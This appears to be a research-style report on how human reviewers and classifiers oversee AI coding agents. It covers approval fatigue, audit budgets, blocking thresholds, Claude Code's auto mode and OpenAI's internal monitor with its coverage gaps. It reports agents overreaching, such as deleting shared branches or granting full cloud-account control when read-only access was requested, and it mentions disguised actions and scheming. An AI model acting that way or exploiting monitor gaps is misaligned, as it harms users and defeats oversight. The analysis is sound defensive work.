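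These habits appear in incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions to run without approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files (a few cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't display the script, which could contain anything. Since people write these reports after something has gone wrong, the counts can't show how risky it is to run actions without approval. But the 31 cases do show that more attention wouldn't always have helped, because the prompt left out what the user needed to know.

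According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, and users see it before they get into the habit of clicking to approve. The difference suggests that people give more thought to questions when they get fewer of them, with more information in each.

However, plans may simply be wrong more often than individual commands, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different one. Nobody has shown that users who reject 39% of plans also catch the dangerous ones. The contrast does show that the same people, using the same product, will often object when they have something they can judge.

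### Careful people still approve without looking

Developers describe their own reviewing more favorably than the tester study does. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim, and 21% that they approve by default. Three quarters said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain privileges. But a third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

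*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Developers who reviewed code carefully were about as likely as the others to approve actions without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference well within chance.

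Developers who knew about the risks didn't review more carefully either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who approve freely know of more problems because they run into more of them. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action in the survey. These are self-reports from a volunteer sample, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a team shouldn't assume that its most security-minded engineers are already reading approval prompts.

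Developers who inspect diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. This may be because of the kind of developer who reads diffs, rather than an effect of reading them. Only 20% of the sample logged or audited their agents' actions, so few would have had a record to go back to.

A classifier could in principle help such reviewers by handling the routine requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

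One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. For a second group, a model approved 8 routine actions and left the group to decide on the other 10, including all 7 that overreached. Overreaching actions made up 70% of what the second group reviewed, compared with 39% for the first group, yet the second group blocked only 54% of them. The difference between 54% and 60% could easily be chance, but there is no sign that filtering made people more alert. Both groups read the same plain description of each action, so the second group wasn't told why the model had left an action to them. An auditor who receives an alarm would normally know at least that something had looked suspicious.

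Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. The two groups had at most 18 decisions to make, about everyday matters, and their prompts described consequences instead of commands. Some of the groups' "failures" may also have been reasonable disagreements about what a helpful assistant should do. In the first group, for example, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

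The third group set standing rules beforehand. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

### Looking for a fault in finished work

Unlike all these people, an auditor has time to investigate. The closest experiment to this is probably in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), where 36 people who knew some Python each worked through six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks that participants had to run. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, and participants could read the code, test it and question the agent for as long as they liked.

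Participants found and fixed the silent defects in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Very few of the failures came from not bothering to check, since participants did more than the required minimum of checking in 65 of the 71 tasks. But often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, which couldn't expose the defect. In 40 tasks they tested something relevant to the requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that revealed the defect. In 5 of those 35, they didn't understand what the evidence meant.

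Participants also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had left the defect in. An audit team that rechecked only the cases its members felt unsure about would therefore miss most of the cases that needed a second look.

Skill and time mattered more. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so this doesn't prove that five more minutes would have helped them catch the defects they missed.

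Feedback may have helped as well. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and in the second half they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent, and they understood the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Catching an obvious error seems to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

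### When the target is rare

In these last two experiments, something was wrong quite often (7 times in 18 for Yan, and in four of six tasks for Dissanayake and colleagues). Real problems can be much rarer among alerts in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews research on the teams that watch company networks for intrusions, and cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. The survey counts alerts on which analysts never reach a decision as one of the signs of alert fatigue. Analysts' skill at judging the alerts they open does not help with these.

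Psychologists have found that people who examine every item miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, a participant looks at a series of images and decides whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the best-known result, from Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Later experiments have found the effect with many kinds of image.

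Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare. Radiologists and airport screeners both show it, and targets appear in well under 1% of their cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those are the worst figures from studies of difficult real tasks, so rarity may not be the only cause.

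The cause seems to be partly that people become less willing to call something a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which searchers who rarely encountered a target answered "absent" sooner, looked at fewer of the objects in each image, and raised fewer false alarms. A person who has opened forty false alarms in a row has good statistical reason to expect another, and so spends less time searching.

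This makes the effect hard to remove by urging people to try harder. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Detection improved only when they inserted short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger financial rewards for some targets improved the detection of rare ones, but prevalence still had the stronger influence.

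Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of fictitious weapons into the images of real bags, which keeps threats from becoming too rare and tests the screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines planted targets of this kind as a remedy for the effect, which it describes as stubborn in most earlier research. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, the older method of having two people screen each image. Double screening would halve the number of cases an audit team could review.

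### What a trained auditor might catch

No published study appears to have measured how often trained auditors recognise a dangerous action in an AI agent's logs. The studies above cannot substitute for that measurement, because they tested how people click at a prompt, find faults in short programs, or spot weapons in pictures.

An auditor with a few cases a day would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, at least when they are as blatant as the ones Anthropic planted. Finding danger is the auditor's whole task, whereas a developer who stops to read a command at the prompt is delaying her own work. The auditor can also read the whole session and spend twenty minutes on it.

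But the auditor didn't set the task and may not know the system. A developer might realise at once that a cluster job belonged to a colleague, while an auditor would have to find out. Participants in Dissanayake's experiment had a written list of requirements, time to test and a fair idea that something might be wrong, yet even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the silent defects. An action that an agent had deliberately disguised would presumably be even harder to catch.

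The research on rare targets applies to how often auditors see dangerous actions, which may differ greatly from how often agents take them. Depending on how rare dangerous actions are, Anthropic's classifier could send auditors mostly real alarms or almost entirely false ones. Searchers start to give up early when almost everything they check is a false alarm. A more precise monitor might therefore send auditors more real cases and also keep them expecting to find some, though Yan's experiment is a reason not to count on the second benefit.

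It's unclear how much of the low-prevalence effect would carry over to reading logs, because reading a log takes minutes of reasoning, while looking at an image takes seconds. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening differs from older vigilance experiments, where the signal appeared only briefly. Mammograms and logs both stay on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so inattention should matter less. But reviewers still have to decide when to stop looking, and the rarity of targets affects that decision.

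Better evidence in each case file might also raise the detection rate. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave coding agents either an ordinary request or a structured brief that required them to list the files they had changed, the commands they had run and any known limitations. Reviewers who didn't know which the agent had received rated the evidence as more sufficient under the structured brief in 22 of 30 paired comparisons, and never rated it less sufficient. But the reviewers were language models, and all the work was correct, so the study didn't test whether better evidence helps reviewers catch dangerous actions. An auditor would also want the commands from the system's own records, because the agent's list could be wrong or incomplete.

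Security teams have methods that could supply the missing figure for how often reviewers catch dangerous actions. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks into the traffic that a security operations centre monitors, then scoring how accurately its analysts identify and investigate them. In the *Cry Wolf* (2020) experiment, 51 people each judged 50 security alerts, with false alarms making up half of the alerts for one group and 86% for the other. A company could combine the two ideas by planting doctored agent sessions in its audit queue and varying the share of false alarms in the queue.

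Testing auditors with planted sessions would mainly take up their time. Suppose a team can do 20 audits a day and uses 2 of them for planted sessions. If its true detection rate were 80%, it would need about 60 planted sessions, or six working weeks, to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to dangers like the ones the team had planted.

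## How do error costs and a fixed number of audits set the threshold?

The right threshold depends on what happens to the actions above it. If the classifier blocks them, the threshold has to balance blocking safe actions against missing dangerous ones. If they go to auditors, the threshold also has to account for the auditors' time, which can almost entirely determine it when the team is small.

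### When to block a call

Suppose a tool call has probability *p* of being dangerous. Let *c* be the cost of blocking a harmless call and *L* the loss from allowing a dangerous one. A block does harm only if the call was harmless, so blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *c* on average. Allowing the call costs *p* × *L* on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

One incident in Anthropic's log was the deletion of "old branches". If a needless block wastes one minute, and restoring the branches would take a working day of 480 minutes, the classifier should block the deletion when the probability of harm is above 1 in 481, or about 0.2%. Most of the calls it blocked near that threshold would be harmless, but blocking them would still be right. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment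 that is most likely legitimate.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *c*, which differs from call to call. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. The range is wider for coding agents. Overwriting a scratch file does almost no harm, but one command that Anthropic's classifier blocked inside the company would have killed processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and interrupted training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

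It's easy to get the costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. Elkan criticises a widely used loan dataset that charges the lender 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the lender's cash either way, so the two costs should be equal. Similarly, the agent has to retry after a block whether or not the call was dangerous. Charging for the retry in both cases changes the rule to *p* > *c* / *L*. For the branches, this moves the threshold from 1 in 481 to 1 in 480. The correction matters only when *L* is not much larger than *c*.

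A wrong value of *p* does more damage. Suppose developers tune a classifier on a test set in which half the calls are dangerous, and it gives some call a 90% chance of being dangerous. If only one call in 1,000 is dangerous in real use, Elkan's correction for the different base rate lowers that probability to about 0.9%, which is still above the threshold for deleting the branches. The correction assumes that dangerous calls look the same in the test set and in real use, which would fail if someone were choosing dangerous calls that look ordinary.

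Language models also misjudge their own chances of being right. For *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, then asked each model to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. Expected cost is lowest when a model escalates whenever its chance of error exceeds the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error, which is the same as the corrected blocking rule. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time also varied widely, even within one family, at 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano.

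This matters for Claude Code because it uses written instructions in place of a threshold, and a new model could apply the same instructions more or less strictly. Anthropic's documentation now describes a setting that lets users choose the classifier model.

Stating the costs in the prompt can help. When errors cost four times as much as escalations, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 65% of the time without being told the costs, 76% when the prompt stated them, and 87% when it could also reason for longer. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs made almost no difference (62% to 64%), but letting it reason first as well raised the rate to 79%. These models were judging their own predictions, not another agent's commands. Still, Anthropic's quick check answers without reasoning, so stating the costs may do little for it.

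### When to audit a call

An audit averts a loss only if the call is dangerous and the auditor recognises the danger. With *h* for the reviewer detection rate and *a* for the cost of an audit, an audit is worth doing when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *a*.

Suppose a twenty-minute audit costs $30 in wages and could avert a loss of $10,000. If auditors recognise half of the dangerous calls they examine, the audit is worth its cost when *p* is above 0.6%. If they recognised only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, *p* would have to be above 2.2%. Under this rule, a company that doubts its auditors should send them fewer, more suspicious cases rather than more cases as a precaution.

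Here *L* means only the loss that the audit can still avert, which is narrower than its meaning in the blocking rule. For a call that is waiting for permission, *L* is the whole loss. For a call that has already run, *L* is whatever the company can restore, plus any later harm that the discovery prevents.

Banks often use both rules together. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes a system with two thresholds. It approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to an analyst. A coding agent could work the same way, though someone would have to wait for the analyst.

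### When there are more cases than audits

The auditing rule assumes that the company can buy another audit whenever one is worthwhile, but there may be nobody available to do it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma in network security, where responding to every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

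With a fixed audit budget, the threshold has to produce about as many flags as the team can examine. For *N* actions and *A* audits, with *b*, *r* and *f* again standing for the base rate, recall and the false-positive rate, the threshold should satisfy

*N* × [*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*] = *A*.

When danger is rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, and the equation reduces to *f* ≈ *A* / *N*. A team with 20 audits a day for 10,000 actions needs a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, and for a million actions it needs 0.002%. The approximation is a little too high when danger is less rare. If 8 of the 20 flags were real, *f* would have to be 0.12% for 10,000 actions. Neither *c* nor *L* appears in the formula, because the team has 20 audits whether a miss costs a thousand dollars or a million.

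This is a practical version of Axelsson's argument that false alarms limit what a detector can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the queue budget as part of a monitor's operating point, and cautions that an improvement measured at a 1% false-positive rate may not hold at another threshold. A team choosing between monitors should therefore compare their recall at the team's own value of *A* / *N*, though published tests may not report recall at that value. For example, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a paper on reviewing suspected fraud, sets its alert model to false-positive rates of 5% and 15%, which would mean 500 or 1,500 false alarms for 10,000 harmless actions.

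The team also has to decide which cases get the 20 places. Suppose three calls are competing for one audit:

| Call | Chance of danger | Detection rate | Avertable loss | Expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a scratch folder | 60% | 90% | $50 | $27 |
| Deletes branches on a shared server | 20% | 80% | $2,000 | $320 |
| Grants administrator access to a cloud account | 2% | 50% | $100,000 | $1,000 |

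The scratch folder would come first if the calls were ranked by probability, but it comes last when they are ranked by expected loss averted. The figures are invented, but the third call resembles one that Anthropic's classifier stopped, in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full control of the account.

In *A new perspective on classification*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) prove that working through cases in order of expected payoff is optimal, even if the number of available investigators is uncertain. If a less valuable case is ahead of a more valuable one, swapping them can't lower the expected total payoff, because the team is at least as likely to reach the earlier position. They also argue that ordinary classifiers are poorly suited to this job because standard training gives as much weight to cases the team will never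 reach as to those near the top. Models they trained to order cases by expected profit achieved higher expected profit and precision on a variety of datasets.

Ranking by expected loss requires the monitor's probabilities to be accurate as well as correctly ordered. Elkan notes that one common kind of classifier gives probabilities that are far too extreme but still tends to put cases in the right order. The right order would be enough if every miss caused the same loss. But when the team multiplies *p* by *L*, an exaggerated probability can move a case above one with a higher true expected loss. The loss estimates will be rough too. Anthropic's 0-to-10 severity scale ranks harms without measuring how large they are, and harm at 10 is surely much more than 10/7 as bad as harm at 7.

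Suppose the team audits its top 20 cases and the 21st would avert an expected loss of $400. One more audit would gain $400 at a cost of $30, so it would be worth $370 to have room for it. That $370 is the shadow price of an audit, meaning the net value of one extra place in the budget. With λ for the shadow price, the auditing rule becomes

*p* × *h* × *L* > *a* + λ.

If the team has time to spare, λ is zero and the original rule applies. If dangerous work arrives faster than the team can examine it, λ may be many times the auditor's wage. A high λ is a reason to hire more auditors, and it also raises the cost of using the team's time for anything else. Using an audit to test the team with a planted session costs $400 in lost protection here, even though wages have not changed.

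Some audits take longer than others. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), which studies how to prioritise security alerts, sets a budget for the total cost of investigations and lets the cost of each one vary with the type of alert. When audit times vary, the team should rank cases by the loss averted per minute. A twenty-minute audit that averts a $300 loss should come before an hour-long audit that averts a $500 loss.

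The analysis so far treats *h* as fixed, but auditors recognise less as they tire. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each one until reliability reaches 20%. On a set of 125 coding-agent actions, sending everything to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. The best policy sent 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, so the percentages mean little for ordinary traffic. But if fatigue works at all like this, each extra audit makes later audits less reliable, an effect that a fixed *h* leaves out.

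The audit budget should therefore not exceed the load at which reviewers' performance starts to decline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each person's review load and recording how long reviewers spend on each request and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. These responses change *N* or *A* without changing the threshold.

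### A worked example with Anthropic's rates

Suppose auto mode's classifier checks 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. Using Anthropic's March error rates, the quick check flags about 858 calls and the slower check then clears about 810 of them. The calls end up in three groups:

| | Calls | Dangerous calls among them | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked after both checks | 48 | 8.3 | 1 in 6 |
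| Flagged by the quick check, then cleared | 810 | 1.0 | 1 in 780 |
| Never flagged | 9,142 | 0.7 | 1 in 13,900 |

Auditing everything the full classifier flagged would mean examining 48 cases, with a precision of 17%. Auditing everything the quick check flagged would mean examining 858, with a precision of 1.1%. The extra 810 audits would show auditors about one more dangerous call, so each further catch takes about 780 audits if they recognise every dangerous call they see. At a detection rate of 50%, it takes 1,560 audits, which at twenty minutes each is 520 hours of work.

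One in 1,000 calls is dangerous. A call that the quick check flagged and the slower check then cleared is hardly more likely to be dangerous than a random call, so the quick check's suspicion is very weak evidence of danger by that point. Its approval is more informative, since a call it allowed is about 14 times less likely to be dangerous than a random one.

A team with 100 audits could examine all 48 blocked calls and 52 of the cleared ones. Those 52 would include 0.07 dangerous calls on average. A team with 20 audits would have to choose among the 48 blocked calls, and it couldn't rank them because the classifier gives only a yes or no. Twenty chosen at random would include between three and four of the eight dangerous calls on average, while a perfect ranking would put all eight in the top 20.

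The results depend heavily on the base rate, which nobody has published for ordinary Claude Code traffic:

| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Flags from full classifier | Precision | Flags from quick check alone | Precision | Audits per further catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 123 | 68% | 935 | 10% | 78 |
| 10 | 48 | 17% | 858 | 1.1% | 780 |
| 1 | 41 | 2.0% | 851 | 0.1% | 7,800 |

Between the last two rows, danger becomes ten times rarer but the number of flags barely changes. A team would therefore have to do some audits, not just look at the length of its queue, to tell which row it was in.

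The example also combines error rates from different datasets, so it assumes that the dangerous calls in ordinary traffic resemble the 52 overeager actions on which Anthropic measured misses. The quick check and the full classifier differ by only about five misses on those 52 actions, so each further catch could easily take anywhere from 400 to 2,500 audits. If the dangerous calls were instead like Anthropic's synthetic data leaks, which the slower check seldom released, each further catch would take about 2,100 audits.

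The false-positive rate may also be off. If the 10,000 real calls that Anthropic tested included a few dangerous ones that nobody had labelled, any correct blocks of those calls would have been counted as false positives, and the rate would be overstated. But if many of the 10,000 were file reads that never reach the classifier, the rate among calls that do reach it would be higher than 0.4%. The example is better for comparing the three groups than for planning how many auditors to hire.

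### Blocked calls and allowed calls

One in six of the 48 blocked calls is dangerous, but the classifier has already stopped them, so auditing them can't avert the losses they would have caused. For these calls, *L* in the auditing rule has to represent some other loss.

Auditing a blocked action is useful mostly for what it shows about the agent. A blocked upload might have been a clumsy attempt to share a report, or the agent might have been following instructions from a hostile web page. In the second case, the auditor would want to know what other instructions the page contained, which other sessions had read it, and whether any related calls got through. The auditor can also find that the block was a mistake caused by an incomplete description of the company's systems. Correcting the description would spare users the same block and auditors the same false alarm in future.

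An audit of an allowed call can find a miss, and finding it early could avert much of the loss. A leaked password may still be valid, for example, or a deleted branch may still exist on a colleague's computer. But among cleared calls only one in 780 is a miss, so auditing a cleared call is worthwhile only if a discovery there averts about 130 times as much loss as a discovery among the blocked calls. For calls that were never flagged, it must avert about 2,400 times as much.

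With the earlier assumptions ($30 an audit and a detection rate of 50%), an audit pays if a discovery prevents a loss of more than about $350 for a blocked call, $47,000 for a cleared call or $830,000 for a call that was never flagged. Few calls could cause a loss of $830,000, so auditing unflagged calls at random to find misses would rarely pay. A team might still audit a small random sample to estimate how many misses there are, but when looking for misses it would do better to audit the allowed calls that could do the most damage, such as changes to production systems or permissions.

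Auditing automated decisions can take up much of the review budget. Deng simulated a fraud system in which the same analysts handled both audits and ordinary reviews. In a test on blockchain transactions, the system decided 81% of cases automatically, but the analysts' workload was still 43% of all cases, and more than half of that was audits. Too few audits delayed automation because it took longer to gather enough evidence to automate a decision, while too many used up the time that automation had saved.

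The auditors may never receive the calls that the quick check flagged and the slower check cleared. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the Claude Code hook that passes on blocked calls runs when the classifier denies an action. A cleared call isn't a denial, so this hook wouldn't send it to the auditors.

### Why convenience raises the threshold

Claude Code's auto mode hands control back to the user after 20 blocks in a session, and needless blocks count toward that limit. A session would reach it after about 235 harmless calls at the quick check's false-positive rate of 8.5%, or about 5,000 at the full classifier's 0.4%.

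The difference determines whether an agent can work alone overnight. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck about an agent he ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If it had made one classified call a minute, the quick check alone would have paused auto mode before 2 a.m., while the full classifier would have blocked about two harmless calls all night.

Auto mode also pauses after three blocks in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would take about 1,800 calls on average, even at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, so the session limit would usually come first. In practice, false alarms are likely to come in runs. For example, an agent that needs a company server nobody has listed as trusted may try several ways to reach it, and the classifier may block each one.

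If a needless block led only to a retry, the blocking rule would set a very low threshold, because almost any serious loss is worse than hundreds of retries. The slower check releases 810 calls, which avoids about 809 needless blocks but lets through one dangerous call. At one minute per block, this is worthwhile only if the dangerous call does less than about 13 hours' worth of damage. If dangerous calls were ten times rarer, the limit would be about 130 hours. Deleting a scratch folder does far less damage than either limit and leaking a customer database does far more, which is an argument for letting the slower check release only calls whose worst outcome is mild.

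But a needless block can do more harm than forcing a retry, because an annoyed user may turn the classifier off. A stricter classifier could therefore end up protecting fewer people. Suppose one false block in 1,000 drives a user to bypass mode for the next 10,000 calls. If 10 of those calls are dangerous, the user loses the 8.3 blocks that the full classifier would have made. Spread over 1,000 false blocks, that loss is about 0.8% of *L* per false block. The blocking rule then gives a threshold of about 0.8% even if the retry itself causes no loss. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting in bypass mode before auto mode became the default.

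The share of sessions that contain a block is a poor guide to whether the threshold is right. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless classified calls would have a 10% chance of at least one block. Vorwerck presents Gusto's figure, that about 10% of sessions include a denial, as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure, unless Gusto's sessions are short or its false-positive rate is lower than Anthropic's.

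Users can reduce needless blocks without letting more dangerous calls through. When too many mundane actions go to review, OpenAI advises Codex users to fix the sandbox boundary first, for example by letting the agent write to a particular scratch directory. It warns against teaching the reviewer to keep approving noisy requests. Anthropic's guide says that listing a company's code repositories and main internal services resolves the most common false positives. This information helps the classifier tell harmless calls from dangerous ones, whereas a higher threshold lets more of both through.

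A company could block only what the full classifier blocks, but record everything the quick check flags so that auditors can review it. The recording wouldn't interrupt users, so the only limit on how much to flag for auditors would be the number of audits. Before auto mode existed, the same Nuro engineer had built a prototype that made flagged actions wait for human review. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to people on Slack. For 10,000 actions, that would be 1,000 requests, each with an agent waiting for the answer.

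### Who pays for each mistake

A needless block makes the user wait and reword the request, and the vendor loses revenue if that user cancels a subscription. Running the classifier also costs money. Since August, Anthropic has not charged users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra tokens, but separate classifier calls still count towards usage on Enterprise plans and API accounts. Enterprise and API customers who send every shell command to the classifier get more coverage, but they pay for more tokens and wait longer.

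A miss mostly hurts people other than the vendor. The user's employer loses data, a colleague loses her branch, or customers' details appear on a public site. The vendor's reputation suffers if the incident becomes public, but the vendor usually doesn't have to repair the damage. The Gusto engineer who checks production work by hand told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". The vendor writes the classifier's instructions, but it sees most of the complaints about blocks and bears only part of the loss from misses. Even if it means well, it is likely to give *c* too much weight and *L* too little.

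The same thing can happen inside a company. A developer who is tired of being blocked can add exceptions, including some that override the organisation's ordinary rules, and the security team then has to deal with whatever gets through. The audits also come out of the security team's budget. Each needless flag uses an audit that could have gone to another case, a loss measured by the shadow price, and the developer whose badly described project caused the flag bears none of it.

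Companies can correct some of this by setting a different threshold for the actions they care about most. Anthropic's guide describes rules that always send certain commands, such as a git push, to a human for approval, although a rule can miss a push written in an unusual form. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told his classifier not to approve emails or other messages to people, which in effect sets the threshold for those messages to zero. He accepts every interruption because he doesn't want Claude to speak to anyone on his behalf.

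## How do after-the-fact monitors share the work with human reviewers?

OpenAI runs the closest working example of a monitor with a small human audit budget. After the company's own coding agents act, a language model reads their sessions, and people investigate the few that look worst. OpenAI has changed the system several times since describing it in March 2026, mostly so that someone can respond sooner after an agent acts.

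### Seven alerts a day

The March version used GPT-5.4 Thinking as its monitor. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the monitor read the whole conversation, including tool calls, their results and the agent's written reasoning, which the approval classifiers in Claude Code and Codex do not receive. It assigned each session a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. Suspicious cases went to members of OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation teams.

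By OpenAI's count, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI designed for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in 150 days is about seven a day. "Tens of millions" means at least ten million sessions, or about 67,000 a day, so even if every alert was false, the monitor wrongly raised a moderate alert on at most about 0.01% of sessions. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.4% of sessions, the rate at which auto mode blocks harmless calls, would have raised about 270 false alarms a day.

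Tarre doesn't say how long each case takes, so seven a day may or may not be a light load. At twenty minutes a case, one person could finish in under two and a half hours. At four hours a case, which seems possible for a long session, OpenAI would need three or four full-time investigators. The staged cases took some of the reviewers' time but may also have kept them alert, since people search less carefully when they almost never find anything.

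### What employees noticed

OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real work, but reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees had separately reported, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. The monitor also performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real use in several respects.

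The comparison with employees' reports is a weak check because people are most likely to report something conspicuous, which a monitor is also likely to catch. Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests how much this can matter. The classifier blocked 89% of all the planted commands, but 96% of the ones testers had refused (137 of 143). Measured only on the commands that people caught, its miss rate would have been 4% instead of 11%.

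Employees may also have reported very few sessions. If they reported ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging all ten. The internal tests could provide a better estimate, because the testers know how many attempts they made, so OpenAI could calculate the share that the monitor flagged. That estimate would still cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers thought to try.

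The monitor also can't catch anything in a session it doesn't receive. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic was uncovered, mainly in bespoke or local setups. That could be up to 10,000 unmonitored sessions in every ten million, ten times the number that triggered a moderate alert. If these sessions resembled the rest, only about one would warrant a moderate alert, but they may not, because people tend to build bespoke setups for unusual work.

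Later evidence suggests a larger gap. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested the system in July and August. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have monitored between May and July might have gone unreviewed, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

### When is an hour too late?

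A review after the event can avert only the harm that hasn't happened yet. If harm builds up evenly over a period *T* and somebody stops it after a delay *d*, the review averts a share of 1 − *d* / *T*. If an agent starts a pointless computing job that would run for 24 hours, stopping it after an hour prevents 96% of the waste. When an agent uploads customer records to a public website, *T* may be a few seconds, in which case a review an hour later averts none of the harm.

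| Action | What a reviewer can do an hour later | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed change in code that nobody has merged | Reject it, with almost nothing lost | Review afterwards |
| Deletion of a file that has a recent backup | Restore it | Review afterwards |
| Extra permissions for an account | Withdraw them and check whether anyone used them | Quick review, or a delay before the change |
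| Password sent to a stranger | Replace it, but not undo what the stranger did with it | Block in advance |
| Deletion of the only copy, or a leak of personal data | Very little | Block in advance |

The same command can belong in different rows, depending on whether its effects can be reversed. Deleting a branch on a shared server is a serious loss unless a colleague has a copy, in which case it is only a nuisance. A company therefore needs to block fewer actions if it makes more of them reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a week.

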